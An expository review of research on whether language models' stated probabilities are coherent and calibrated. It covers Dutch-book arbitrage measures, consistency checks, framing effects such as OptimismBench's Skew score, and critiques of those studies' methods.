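In a rival theory from Costello and Watts, the person misreads each imagined case with some probability d and has no prior, so the average judgment is (1 − 2d)θ + d. That is the same straight line if d = β ÷ (N + 2β), so average judgments can't distinguish the two theories, and Zhu and Griffiths concede that their results don't. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because one can describe next-token prediction as implicit Bayesian inference, but that description assumes, among other things, that the model's stated probability matches its underlying one.

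They also asked the models each question five times. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0 or 100%, so a plot of variance against average is an inverted U, as it is for people. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this shape because a count of imagined cases varies most when θ is 50%. But any bounded scale tends to produce it, since answers that average 2% cannot vary much, so the curve is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

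Under either theory, the probabilities of an event and its complement would still add up to 100% on average, because a pull toward 50% raises the lower one by as much as it reduces the higher one. A model can therefore pass this check and fail others.

### Ten checks on forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether the coherence of a model's forecasts could stand in for their accuracy while outcomes are unknown. They took questions from prediction sites and generated others from news articles, then built sets of logically related questions for ten coherence checks. Eight models answered each question separately, with and without instructions to reason first.

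The researchers treated the stated probabilities as market prices and calculated how much guaranteed profit a trader could make from them. They counted a violation when the contradiction was at least as bad as stating 50% for an event and 60% for its negation. By that standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on the prediction-site questions. It failed 56% of the checks in which the second question paraphrased the first.

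For some of the checks, the table gives the correlation between forecasters' violations and their Brier scores, to show whether coherence goes with accuracy. The last column shows whether a forecaster who always says 50% would pass the check.

| Check | Prediction-site questions | News questions | Always 50% passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
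| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| P(A and B) within its logical limits | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| An event and its negation sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

On the news questions, the three checks that an always-50% forecaster fails have the highest correlations of the ten. Perhaps the other checks are less informative because a model can pass them by hedging. The pattern is weaker on the prediction-site questions.

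Part of the correlation may reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, the academic test, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the prediction-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. These correlations are not far below the ones for all ten checks together.

Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions between them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate against real outcomes.

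### Guaranteed profit as a complete test

A list of checks can miss contradictions, and passing one check is weak evidence that a model will pass another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), for instance, five models rarely gave "A and B" a higher probability than A, but they reversed the expected order in 28 to 33% of comparisons where a probability should change steadily with a dose.

Bruno de Finetti published a theorem in 1937 that provides a complete test of coherence. Suppose a forecaster states probabilities for a finite set of events and accepts bets at those odds. The probabilities fit some probability distribution if and only if no bettor can make a Dutch book, a combination of bets that guarantees the bettor a profit whatever happens. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that a model that passes this test therefore cannot fail any other test of coherence on the same answers.

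Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of forecasts is. A bet of one unit on an event costs its stated probability p and pays 1 if the event happens. The bettor may also sell such a bet, collecting p and paying out 1 if the event happens. If the bettor stakes bᵢ on event i, with negative numbers for sales, the measure is

arbitrage profit = the largest value, over all stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the lowest possible Σ bᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ),

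where yᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't, and "lowest possible" refers to the outcome that is worst for the bettor.

If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 45% chance of not passing, a bettor can sell half a unit of a bet on each outcome, priced at the model's probabilities. The bettor collects 0.35 + 0.225 = 0.575 and pays out 0.5 whether or not the bill passes, for a guaranteed profit of 0.075. The nearest coherent forecast is 62.5% and 37.5%, which lowers each probability by 0.075.

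For any set of events, the arbitrage profit equals the largest change to any one probability in the nearest coherent forecast, where "nearest" means that this largest change is as small as possible. If the odds were coherent, the bettor's expected profit under the corresponding distribution would be zero, so any guaranteed profit must come from the differences between the stated and the coherent probabilities. With total stakes of at most 1, that profit can't exceed the largest difference. The bettor can always reach this limit, which follows from the minimax theorem of game theory.

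In one especially incoherent case, a model stated a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model stated 0.8167 for the whole range from −1 to 1. At these prices, a bettor could buy a bet on each part that pays a third of a unit if the return falls there, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a bet on the whole range with the same payout for 0.2722. If the return falls in the range, the bettor receives a third and pays out a third, and otherwise none of the bets pays out. The bettor keeps 0.011 either way. Raising the two smaller probabilities by 0.011 each and lowering the larger one by 0.011 would make the forecast coherent.

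This measure gives contradictions of the same size the same score anywhere on the probability scale. Stating 50% and 60% for an event and its negation gives a profit of 0.05, and so does stating 89% and 1%. The measure that Paleka and colleagues use gives about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because it puts more weight on errors near 0% and 100%.

### Results for 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date, making 100 stock-days. They gave the models each stock's previous 60 daily returns without its name. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one, and the researchers asked about each event in a separate session.

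GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the lowest average arbitrage profit, at 0.0021. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199, so the coherent forecast nearest to its answers typically differed from at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models gave probabilities to four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, which is too small to explain even the lowest average.

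Incoherence varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and Brier score.

Two facts make the difference in spread less surprising. Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, so much of each Brier score comes from the uncertainty of the events. A small contradiction also reduces accuracy only slightly. Replacing probabilities of 70% that the bill passes and 45% that it fails with 62.5% and 37.5% improves the average Brier score of the two forecasts by 0.0056, whether or not the bill passes. For an event and its negation, this guaranteed improvement is the square of the arbitrage profit, so a profit of 0.0021 would mean an improvement of only about 0.000004.

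Incoherence also grew when the questions linked several stocks or days. Adding events to a set can never lower the arbitrage profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets that all had eight events. In some of these sets, the joint events added up exactly to one of the single events. Those sets had a higher average profit, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

### Asking together, averaging and irrelevant remarks

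Andrews and Sarkar then varied how they asked for the probabilities, using only GPT-OSS-120B. Incoherence fell when they asked about an event and its complement in the same prompt, but rose when the paired events had a looser logical relation. Asking about all 14 events at once reduced it almost to zero, to about the level that rounding would produce.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model that sees all the options together can make its numbers fit by simple arithmetic, so the last result doesn't show that the model's separate forecasts come from one coherent view. People usually ask one question at a time, without listing every related event. Still, the result suggests that the model can produce a coherent set of numbers if it considers the related events, which is partly why Andrews and Sarkar propose arbitrage profit as a training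 signal.

Averaging up to five answers to the same question helped only a little. The model gave the same number all five times in 95% of cases, so there was little random error to remove.

Incoherence fell when the prompt included the number of the 60 past returns in each range. It rose sharply when the model had to count them itself and use the proportions as a starting point, perhaps because its counts differed between sessions. Naming the company raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline raised it more.

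The researchers also inserted one of seven notes from the person asking for the forecast. At least six of them significantly increased incoherence, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and from one in which a self-described non-expert guessed "around 70%". Some notes increased incoherence about tenfold. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was only 0.0021 without a note, so even a tenfold increase leaves it far more coherent than Mistral Small 3.2 was without one.

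A note about optimism might reasonably change a forecast if the person has some reason to be optimistic, but the answers should still have agreed with one another because the same note accompanied every question. If a remark about 70% pulled every answer toward 70%, the probabilities of an event and its complement would add up to more than 100%. Arbitrage profit can miss other effects of irrelevant remarks. If the mention of coffee made the model more pessimistic about the stock but left its probabilities consistent with one another, the profit would not change.

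All these results concern stock returns and may not carry over to elections or medical questions. Andrews and Sarkar also don't know whether the 15 models would keep their ranking under a different elicitation method. They chose GPT-OSS-120B for the detailed experiments partly because it seemed unusually coherent in early trials, so other models may respond differently to the notes. Coherent forecasts also aren't necessarily sensible, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

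### Random variation and lasting contradictions

Two forecasts can disagree because the model's answers vary at random or because it consistently judges related questions differently. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated these causes using the law of total probability. In one example, news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One source is either careful, with a probability of 0.258, or careless, with a probability of 0.742. The chance of closure is 0.114 if that source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

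0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers separately and compared the direct answer with the one implied by the others. The two answers differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The other five models were less coherent. Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

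GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. To find out how much of the gap was random, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". After a correction for variation between wordings, the typical gap was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's gap is compatible with zero. Averaging over wordings would therefore reduce GLM's gap much more than Gemini's. Gemini's remaining gaps varied from item to item, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove them either. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 83 comparisons per model.

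Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found that the choice between stated and token probabilities can reverse the direction of the error. They asked whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not, so the two probabilities should sum to 100%. Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities summed to 105% on average, while its token probabilities for "yes" summed to 74%. By the token probabilities, the model favoured "no" for both questions in 196 of 480 pairs.

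They ran the same test on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Its complement sum differed from 100% by 6.4 points on average, about five times the difference that variation between identical requests would produce. When exactly one of three labels applied, its probabilities for the three added up to 114%.

### What coherence adds to calibration

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still contradict itself on every question. Suppose 50 of 100 bills pass, and a model gives every bill a 50% chance of passing. When asked about failure instead, it gives 50 of the bills an 80% chance of failing, and 40 of those fail. It gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of those fail. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but the probabilities of passing and failing add up to 130% for half of the bills and 70% for the rest. Only a comparison of the two answers for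 each bill reveals this. The comparison also shows that the answers about passing could be better, because the answers about failing separate the bills more likely to fail from those more likely to pass.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that calibration is insufficient partly for this reason. They had a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters answer each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times, and after each answer they asked it how likely that answer was to be correct. The probabilities of the different answers to one question should add up to no more than 100%. On average, the total differed from 100% by about 500 percentage points. A model that gave six different answers and stated a probability near 100% for each would produce a difference of that size.

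Matta and colleagues also test questions with two steps, such as where the director of *Jaws* was born. Confidence in the answer to the whole question should not exceed confidence in the answer to the second step alone, where Steven Spielberg was born, because the whole question also requires identifying him as the director. The stated probabilities broke this rule in only 4.9% of cases, but the researchers don't count that as a success because nearly all the probabilities were close to 100%, which left little room for a violation.

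When the researchers measured confidence by agreement among the 16 samples, the rate was 31%. They take this as evidence that the model itself is incoherent, but chance could account for much of it. If a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time to both questions, the two-step question will show higher agreement in about 43% of comparisons. The researchers reply that violations did not shrink with more samples, but their figures for this come from a different check, on rewording.

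Calibration and coherence seem to be related, although Matta and colleagues suggest they are not. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B to think step by step, its calibration error fell by 22% and its violations of the rule for "A and B" fell by 41%. The correlations in the studies of forecasts and stock returns also suggest that more coherent probabilities tend to be more accurate, though neither coherence nor accuracy guarantees the other.

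Coherence can also help identify a model's unreliable answers. In all seven models that Potash tested, answers with larger gaps had larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the gap doesn't show which one to trust. When the two answers were far apart, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the answer calculated from the parts was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5.

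## Experiments that change the wording of the question

A framing experiment shows an effect of wording if the answers to two versions of a question differ by more than repeated answers to the same version do.

Lovering and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Language Model Probabilities Are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), using token probabilities instead of stated ones. They gave models sentences about, for example, someone drawing a marble from a bag with known numbers of each colour, and looked up the probabilities of the possible next words. If three quarters of the marbles are red and the rest are blue, "red" should be three times as probable as "blue". The models' probabilities often departed from the right proportions and varied with the order of the options. GPT-4o mini tended to favour the first option named and Llama 3.1 8B the second. These results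 concern the word a model would write next, so a model that strongly favours "red" may still answer "75%" when asked for the probability.

### The same outcome as success and as failure

*OptimismBench* applies the idea to stated probabilities. It consists of 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work, business, health habits and public policy. In one of them, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but finds some topics less familiar than others. The researchers ask a model how likely the student is to pass and, in a separate request, how likely the student is not to pass. They combine the two answers, both in percent, into a score called Skew:

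Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

They call a model optimistic if its average Skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. GPT-5.4 stated a 72% chance of passing the exam and a 20% chance of not passing, which gives a Skew of −8.

Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average. GLM-4.7-Flash had the highest, at +16.6, followed by Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini at +13.1. GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged +4.2. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages. The margins of error are about 2 to 3 points, so chance doesn't explain these results.

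The score also seems to be a stable property of each model. When the researchers translated the scenarios, a model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across six languages, compared with 7.2 points across models in the same language. Changing the level of detail in the instructions or the randomness of the sampling didn't reverse the score's sign in any of the models they checked.

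As a control, the researchers used 15 questions that gave the probability or made it easy to calculate, such as the chance of two heads in a row. Every model's Skew was zero on these questions. The researchers conclude that the distortion arises only when a model has to form a probability itself.

### What Skew measures

The formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which is the complement sum minus 100. Swapping the two answers leaves it unchanged, so it can't show whether a model favours good outcomes over bad ones.

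A model that states 90% for success and 10% for failure in every scenario has a Skew of 0, even though its forecasts are very favorable. A model that states 30% for success and 80% for failure has a Skew of +10, which counts as optimistic, even though it rates failure as much more likely. The paper's opening example is a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its Skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic.

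The researchers split Skew into its two parts for six of the models, using a smaller set of runs. The table shows the average answers. The last column averages each model's two estimates of the chance of success, which are its direct answer and 100 minus its answer for failure.

| | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Average implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
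| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

The paper defines classical optimism as an average above 50% for success and below 50% for failure, and none of the six models fits it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro meet the paper's definition of pessimism, although its main table lists both as optimistic. The supposedly pessimistic Claude Sonnet 4.6 is below 50% on both questions, and in the last column it is level with Claude Haiku 4.5 and slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

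The researchers acknowledge part of this, attributing GPT-5.4 mini's score to inflating both answers rather than to optimism. But 50% isn't a good standard for optimism either, because nobody knows how often the successes in these invented scenarios would happen. If 70% of such students pass, an estimate of 57% is too pessimistic.

A simpler explanation for a positive Skew is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever statement one is asked about. A model that adds a few points to the probability of any event named in the question will have a positive Skew even if it has no preference for good outcomes. The paper says its design separates acquiescence from optimism, but it reports no test of acquiescence. It reports that two models' answers changed by less than 2 points when the scenario was about "you" or a friend instead of "a person". This is some evidence that the models weren't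 trying to please the user, but it doesn't rule out acquiescence. A better test would use pairs of outcomes that are neither good nor bad, because optimism couldn't raise their complement sum.

The remaining finding is that most of these models overstate the probability of whatever they are asked about, by an amount that depends on the model. The average error per answer is half of Skew, so GLM-4.7-Flash's answers are 8.3 points too high on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6's are 3.9 points too low. Differences in Skew between models must also be halved. On the health questions, GPT-5.4 mini's Skew was 30 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The paper describes this as a 30-point difference in the models' answers, but the average difference per answer is 15 points.

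The pull toward 50% that Zhu and Griffiths inferred from their probability identities can't explain these errors, because the probabilities of an event and its complement would still add up to 100%. A model may well have both distortions.

### Eleven models before and after post-training

The researchers also compared base models, which have only been through pretraining, with the chat models that the same developers made from them.

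| | Skew of base model | Skew of chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
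| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

In the table, skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. The two models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining, so post-training probably caused the change. The difference between the families counts against the claim that post-training always makes models overstate probabilities.

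Post-training doesn't reliably make the answers more coherent either. The bias moved further from zero in two of the five Qwen pairs, three of the four Llama pairs and Gemma, although the paper says that post-training compressed it in all five Qwen pairs.

The base models are an unreliable baseline because they don't consistently answer questions. Only about 60% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models were usable, and only 11% of those from Mistral's. The Llama 3.2 1B base model's Skew of −33.7 means that its answers averaged about 33% over both kinds of question combined, when they should average 50%. The change to +7.3 may show that the model learned to answer in the requested form without changing how likely it takes the events to be.

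The pairs within a family also aren't independent, since one company probably used similar methods for all of them. The evidence therefore comes mainly from two companies' methods. The researchers hypothesize that the companies rewarded different qualities during training, such as truthfulness or helpfulness, but they don't test this.

### Added sentences, a warning and stronger evidence

Another *OptimismBench* experiment added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to each scenario. Estimates for the two versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The added sentences contain evidence, although the paper treats the difference as sensitivity to narrative framing. In a scenario about a startup, the favourable sentence said that several customers had renewed their contracts repeatedly, and the unfavourable one said that expenses were rising almost as fast as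 revenue. A sensible forecaster would change the estimate too, and the experiment can't show how large the change should be. The remark about morning coffee in the stock-return study by Andrews and Sarkar is a clearer test of framing because it contains no evidence.

The researchers then warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they describe as about a third of its Skew of +10.0, but the two numbers aren't comparable. If the answers about success and failure both fell by 3.6 points, Skew would fall by 7.2. If the model had followed the warning exactly, by lowering its answers about success and raising those about failure equally, Skew would not have changed.

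The same paper found that models often reverse the expected order of probabilities in a test where the evidence gets stronger over four steps. It also reports results for three of the five models on this test and the "A and B" test in nine other languages. In those languages, reversal rates ranged from 26 to 47%, and error rates for "A and B" ranged from 0 to 15%.

A model that ranked the steps at random would get about half of the comparisons wrong. The researchers suggest that post-training corrects errors about single probabilities more easily than errors across a series of steps. They tested only chat models, so they can't tell how much post-training contributed to either result.

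### Outcomes that someone wants

One way to test whether a model favours good outcomes is to vary how much somebody wants an outcome while keeping its probability fixed. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) did this with four models in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*. For example, they told a model that 100 simulations had put the chance of drawing a blue ball from an urn at 50%, then asked it for the probability. Other versions concerned a hurricane, a football match and a game of quidditch, the fictional sport in *Harry Potter*. The outcome ranged from very bad to very good for the person in the scenario. They had the model answer without a role, imagine itself in the situation, or play a named character.

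When the models had no role to play, they stated the probability they had been told. Only two models clearly overstated the chance of outcomes their character wanted and understated the chance of outcomes it dreaded, and they did so only when playing a sports fan. When the simulations gave a team a 50% chance, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 66.5% for a football win that its character badly wanted and 40% for one that the character dreaded. DeepSeek V3 stated 62.5% and 33% for quidditch. No model showed this effect with the urn.

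The researchers then repeated the urn test with ten models, but told them to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide the answer where appropriate. In one condition they added, "You feel really hopeful about the outcome." Three models now gave higher probabilities to good outcomes and lower ones to bad outcomes. The difference was largest for Claude Opus 3, which gave 65.7% for a very good outcome and 35.5% for a very bad one. Three models also gave neutral outcomes more than 50%, and their explanations mentioned feeling optimistic.

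This design can detect optimism, which Skew can't, but the experiments don't show whether a model is too optimistic when it has to estimate a real project's chance of success. The prompt supplied the probability, and *OptimismBench* also found no distortion when its prompts did the same. When a model plays a hopeful fan, the probability it states may be a guess about what the fan would believe. All ten models also date from early 2025 or before.

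### Edited versions of famous problems

People choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programmes. In the first version, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the second version, 400 people die for certain under one programme, and the other has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but 72% of respondents chose the certain option in the first and 22% in the second.

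In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, an original framing problem and an edited version of it. With both orders of the options pooled, Jev chose the certain option in at least 97% of its answers to every version, so its choices alone showed almost no effect of framing.

Its probabilities changed much more. In the original problem, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points, from about 5% to about 40%. In the edited problem, it lowered that probability by 11 points, from about 30% to about 20%. The choice stayed the same because the risky option remained below 50%.

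These are probabilities of answer options, not of events. Jev's developer says it trained the probabilities to match outcomes, but this problem has no correct option because both have the same expected result. The probabilities therefore can't be right or wrong as a forecast can. They would still matter to software that acts only when Jev's probability for an option is above, say, 90%.

The reversal shows how little a researcher can learn about a model from one framing problem. Imperatrice and colleagues sent each version to Jev hundreds of times, so their margins of error are under a point, but those margins apply only to these two texts. They would need many different problems to estimate a general effect of describing outcomes as losses.

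Familiarity with the original problem may partly explain the framing result, since Jev's training data may include many descriptions of how people respond to it. Familiarity may also have affected Jev's answers to another famous problem, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. The first can't be less likely than the second. Jev chose correctly in all 500 answers to the original version and wrongly in all 500 answers to an edited version, where it gave the correct option a probability of only 2 to 3%. Over 30 problems of this kind, 54% of its answers were wrong.

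Irrelevant numbers and the order of options affected Jev's answers too. In one experiment, the researchers mentioned the sum of two dice before asking for a shoplifter's sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. Jev's average sentence was 6.34 months when the sum was 2 and 6.81 months when it was 12. In another, Jev chose between removing one risk completely and a larger total reduction in harm. It chose the larger reduction 99.6% of the time when that option came second and 65.6% of the time when it came first.

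### Asking for several estimates

Asking a model for several estimates might reduce the distortion in its first one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compares a single estimate with the weighted average of five. The model gives all five estimates and their weights in one answer, and a program calculates the average.

Jhang registered 45 tests in advance, some of the distortions themselves and others of whether five estimates reduce them. Eleven confirmed an effect in one direction or the other, but only one effect clearly exceeded the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. Models told that an event has happened should give it a probability of 100%. With five weighted estimates, GPT-OSS-120B's average error on this question grew by about 10 points, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell by about 4.

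The tests also covered hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to exaggerate how predictable it was. When Jhang revealed the outcome and told the models to ignore it, four of them instead gave it a slightly lower probability than when they did not know it. No test confirmed that models favour an option merely because the scenario calls it the current state or the default.

A later part of the study tests framing in problems with known answers. Suppose 60% of people belong to group A, where half succeed, and 40% to group B, where 40% succeed. The overall chance of success is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%. A second version gives the failure rates, 50% and 60%, and still asks for the chance of success. The table shows the results for four models, in percentage points. The last column covers separate problems in which the model must update a starting probability using new evidence.

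| | Difference between the two wordings | Average error on these problems | Average error when updating a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 9.22 | 7.89 | 5.05 |
| Arithmetic first, then one estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Five estimates | 0.16 | 0.08 | 7.75 |
| Five weighted estimates | 4.04 | 2.13 | 10.51 |

The difference between the wordings disappeared when the models worked through the arithmetic, so it seems to come from skipped or mistaken calculations rather than an attraction to positive words. Using five estimates without weights also removed almost all of the difference, but it made the errors on the updating problems worse.

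Asking for weights worsened the results in both kinds of problem. Jhang also averaged the same estimates without the weights, and the difference between wordings changed by less than 0.1 points. The harm therefore came from asking for the weights, not from using them in the average.

These comparisons used four models and a small set of problems, and the models differed widely. Most of the reduction in error from using five weighted estimates instead of one came from Gemma 4 26B. Arithmetic works only when the question contains the necessary numbers. The student's exam example in *OptimismBench* allows no such calculation, so the same instruction may not help there.

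Unusual scales didn't make the models more accurate either. When Jhang asked for answers from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100, the models were much less likely to repeat a number from the question, but their average error on updating problems grew by about 7 points.

### Advice when the probability is given

A model can have the right probability and still give inconsistent advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* with 240 invented decisions about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. The prompt states the probability, for example as "80% chance of success" or as "20% chance of not succeeding". The model then recommends yes or no, or says it is uncertain.

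Across seven models, changing the wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Only 0.63% of cases switched between yes and no, and all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common change was from uncertain when the model read about the chance of success to no when it read about the chance of failure. The next most common was from yes to uncertain. GPT-4o mini changed its answer in 63% of cases, and the other six models in 22 to 33%.

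Random variation explains only part of this. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, the recommendation differed in 7.1% of comparisons between repeats of the same wording and in 34.3% of comparisons between different wordings.

The wording also affected the tone of the advice. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they judged that answers to the failure wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 versus 3.24) and were more directive (3.55 versus 3.23).

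Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the changes in recommendation from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and rely on them reduced the changes only to 22.8%. The models could almost certainly subtract 20 from 100, so the problem seems to be which number they focus on when making a recommendation.

This distortion is in the model's advice rather than in a probability it states. Better calibration wouldn't necessarily remove it, because the model doesn't have to estimate anything. Most of the scenarios have no correct recommendation. A person who mentions only the chance of failure may be worried about it, so a more cautious reply could be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues note that consistent advice can still be bad advice.

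*OptimismBench* also includes a small trial with recommendations. Models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. For six of seven models, the two ratings added up to less than 100, which the paper interprets as caution. But unlike probabilities, the two ratings need not add up to 100, because one can be lukewarm about both approving a cycle lane now and postponing it for further study.

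### Decisions with a stated rule

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a model behaves as if it had one degree of belief about each event. They tested nine models in three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment will have the higher average result. Each area had 500 cases, and the models answered 16 questions about each case. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers then estimated a single number between 0 and 1 for each case and tested how well it predicted answers left out of the estimate.

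For the most capable models, the number predicted the answers well. The model's own stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of that number, which the researchers had estimated from all the other answers. Stated probabilities were much less informative about the decisions of weaker models.

To test framing, Smolin and Wilder gave the same decision rule in three forms. One tells the model to act if the probability is above a threshold. Another says how much worse it is to miss a true case than to act on a false one. The third offers a bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. With probability p, the bet has a positive expected value if

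p × r > 1 − p, that is, p > 1 ÷ (r + 1).

For r = 2, the threshold is one third. Treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm gives the same threshold, so all three forms should lead to the same decision.

Weaker models acted at different thresholds depending on the form, and often needed a higher probability before they would bet. Smolin and Wilder report that these effects are largely absent in the strongest models. Their plot of the thresholds gives little direct evidence for this claim, because it shows only three models, the strongest of which is GPT-5.6 Terra. However, for the most capable models, a formula fitted to two of the forms predicted decisions in the third very accurately, which supports the claim. Smolin and Wilder also point out that refusing a favourable bet isn't necessarily irrational, since it may reflect a dislike of risk.

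This result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result. Smolin and Wilder gave the models an explicit rule and only two options, to act or not to act. Zhang and colleagues gave no rule and allowed the answer "uncertain", which was involved in almost all the changes they found. Their results also don't show a clear advantage for stronger models, since GPT-5 changed its recommendation more often than GPT-4.1 mini (33% compared with 29%).

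Some of the variation in stated probabilities comes from the model's reasoning rather than the question. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences in the reasoning. Averaging the answers would therefore help more if the model reasoned afresh each time than if it only repeated the final answer.

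All three forms of the rule concern the probability that the same event happens, and the researchers never asked about its negation. A model could therefore pass this test and still state 60% for an event and 50% for its negation.

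## Evidence from before and after training, and from inside the network

Overconfidence could arise at several stages. Pretraining may leave the network with little information about which answers are right, post-training may distort that information, or the information may survive but have little effect on the number the model writes. Researchers have looked for the cause by comparing models before and after post-training and by studying the network's internal activity.

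### Token probabilities before post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested pretrained models from Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the options of each question (A), (B), (C) and so on, and measured the token probability of each letter. Because each option has a single label, its probability isn't split among paraphrases. The largest models were well calibrated on many sets of questions, even on logic puzzles that were hard for them. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

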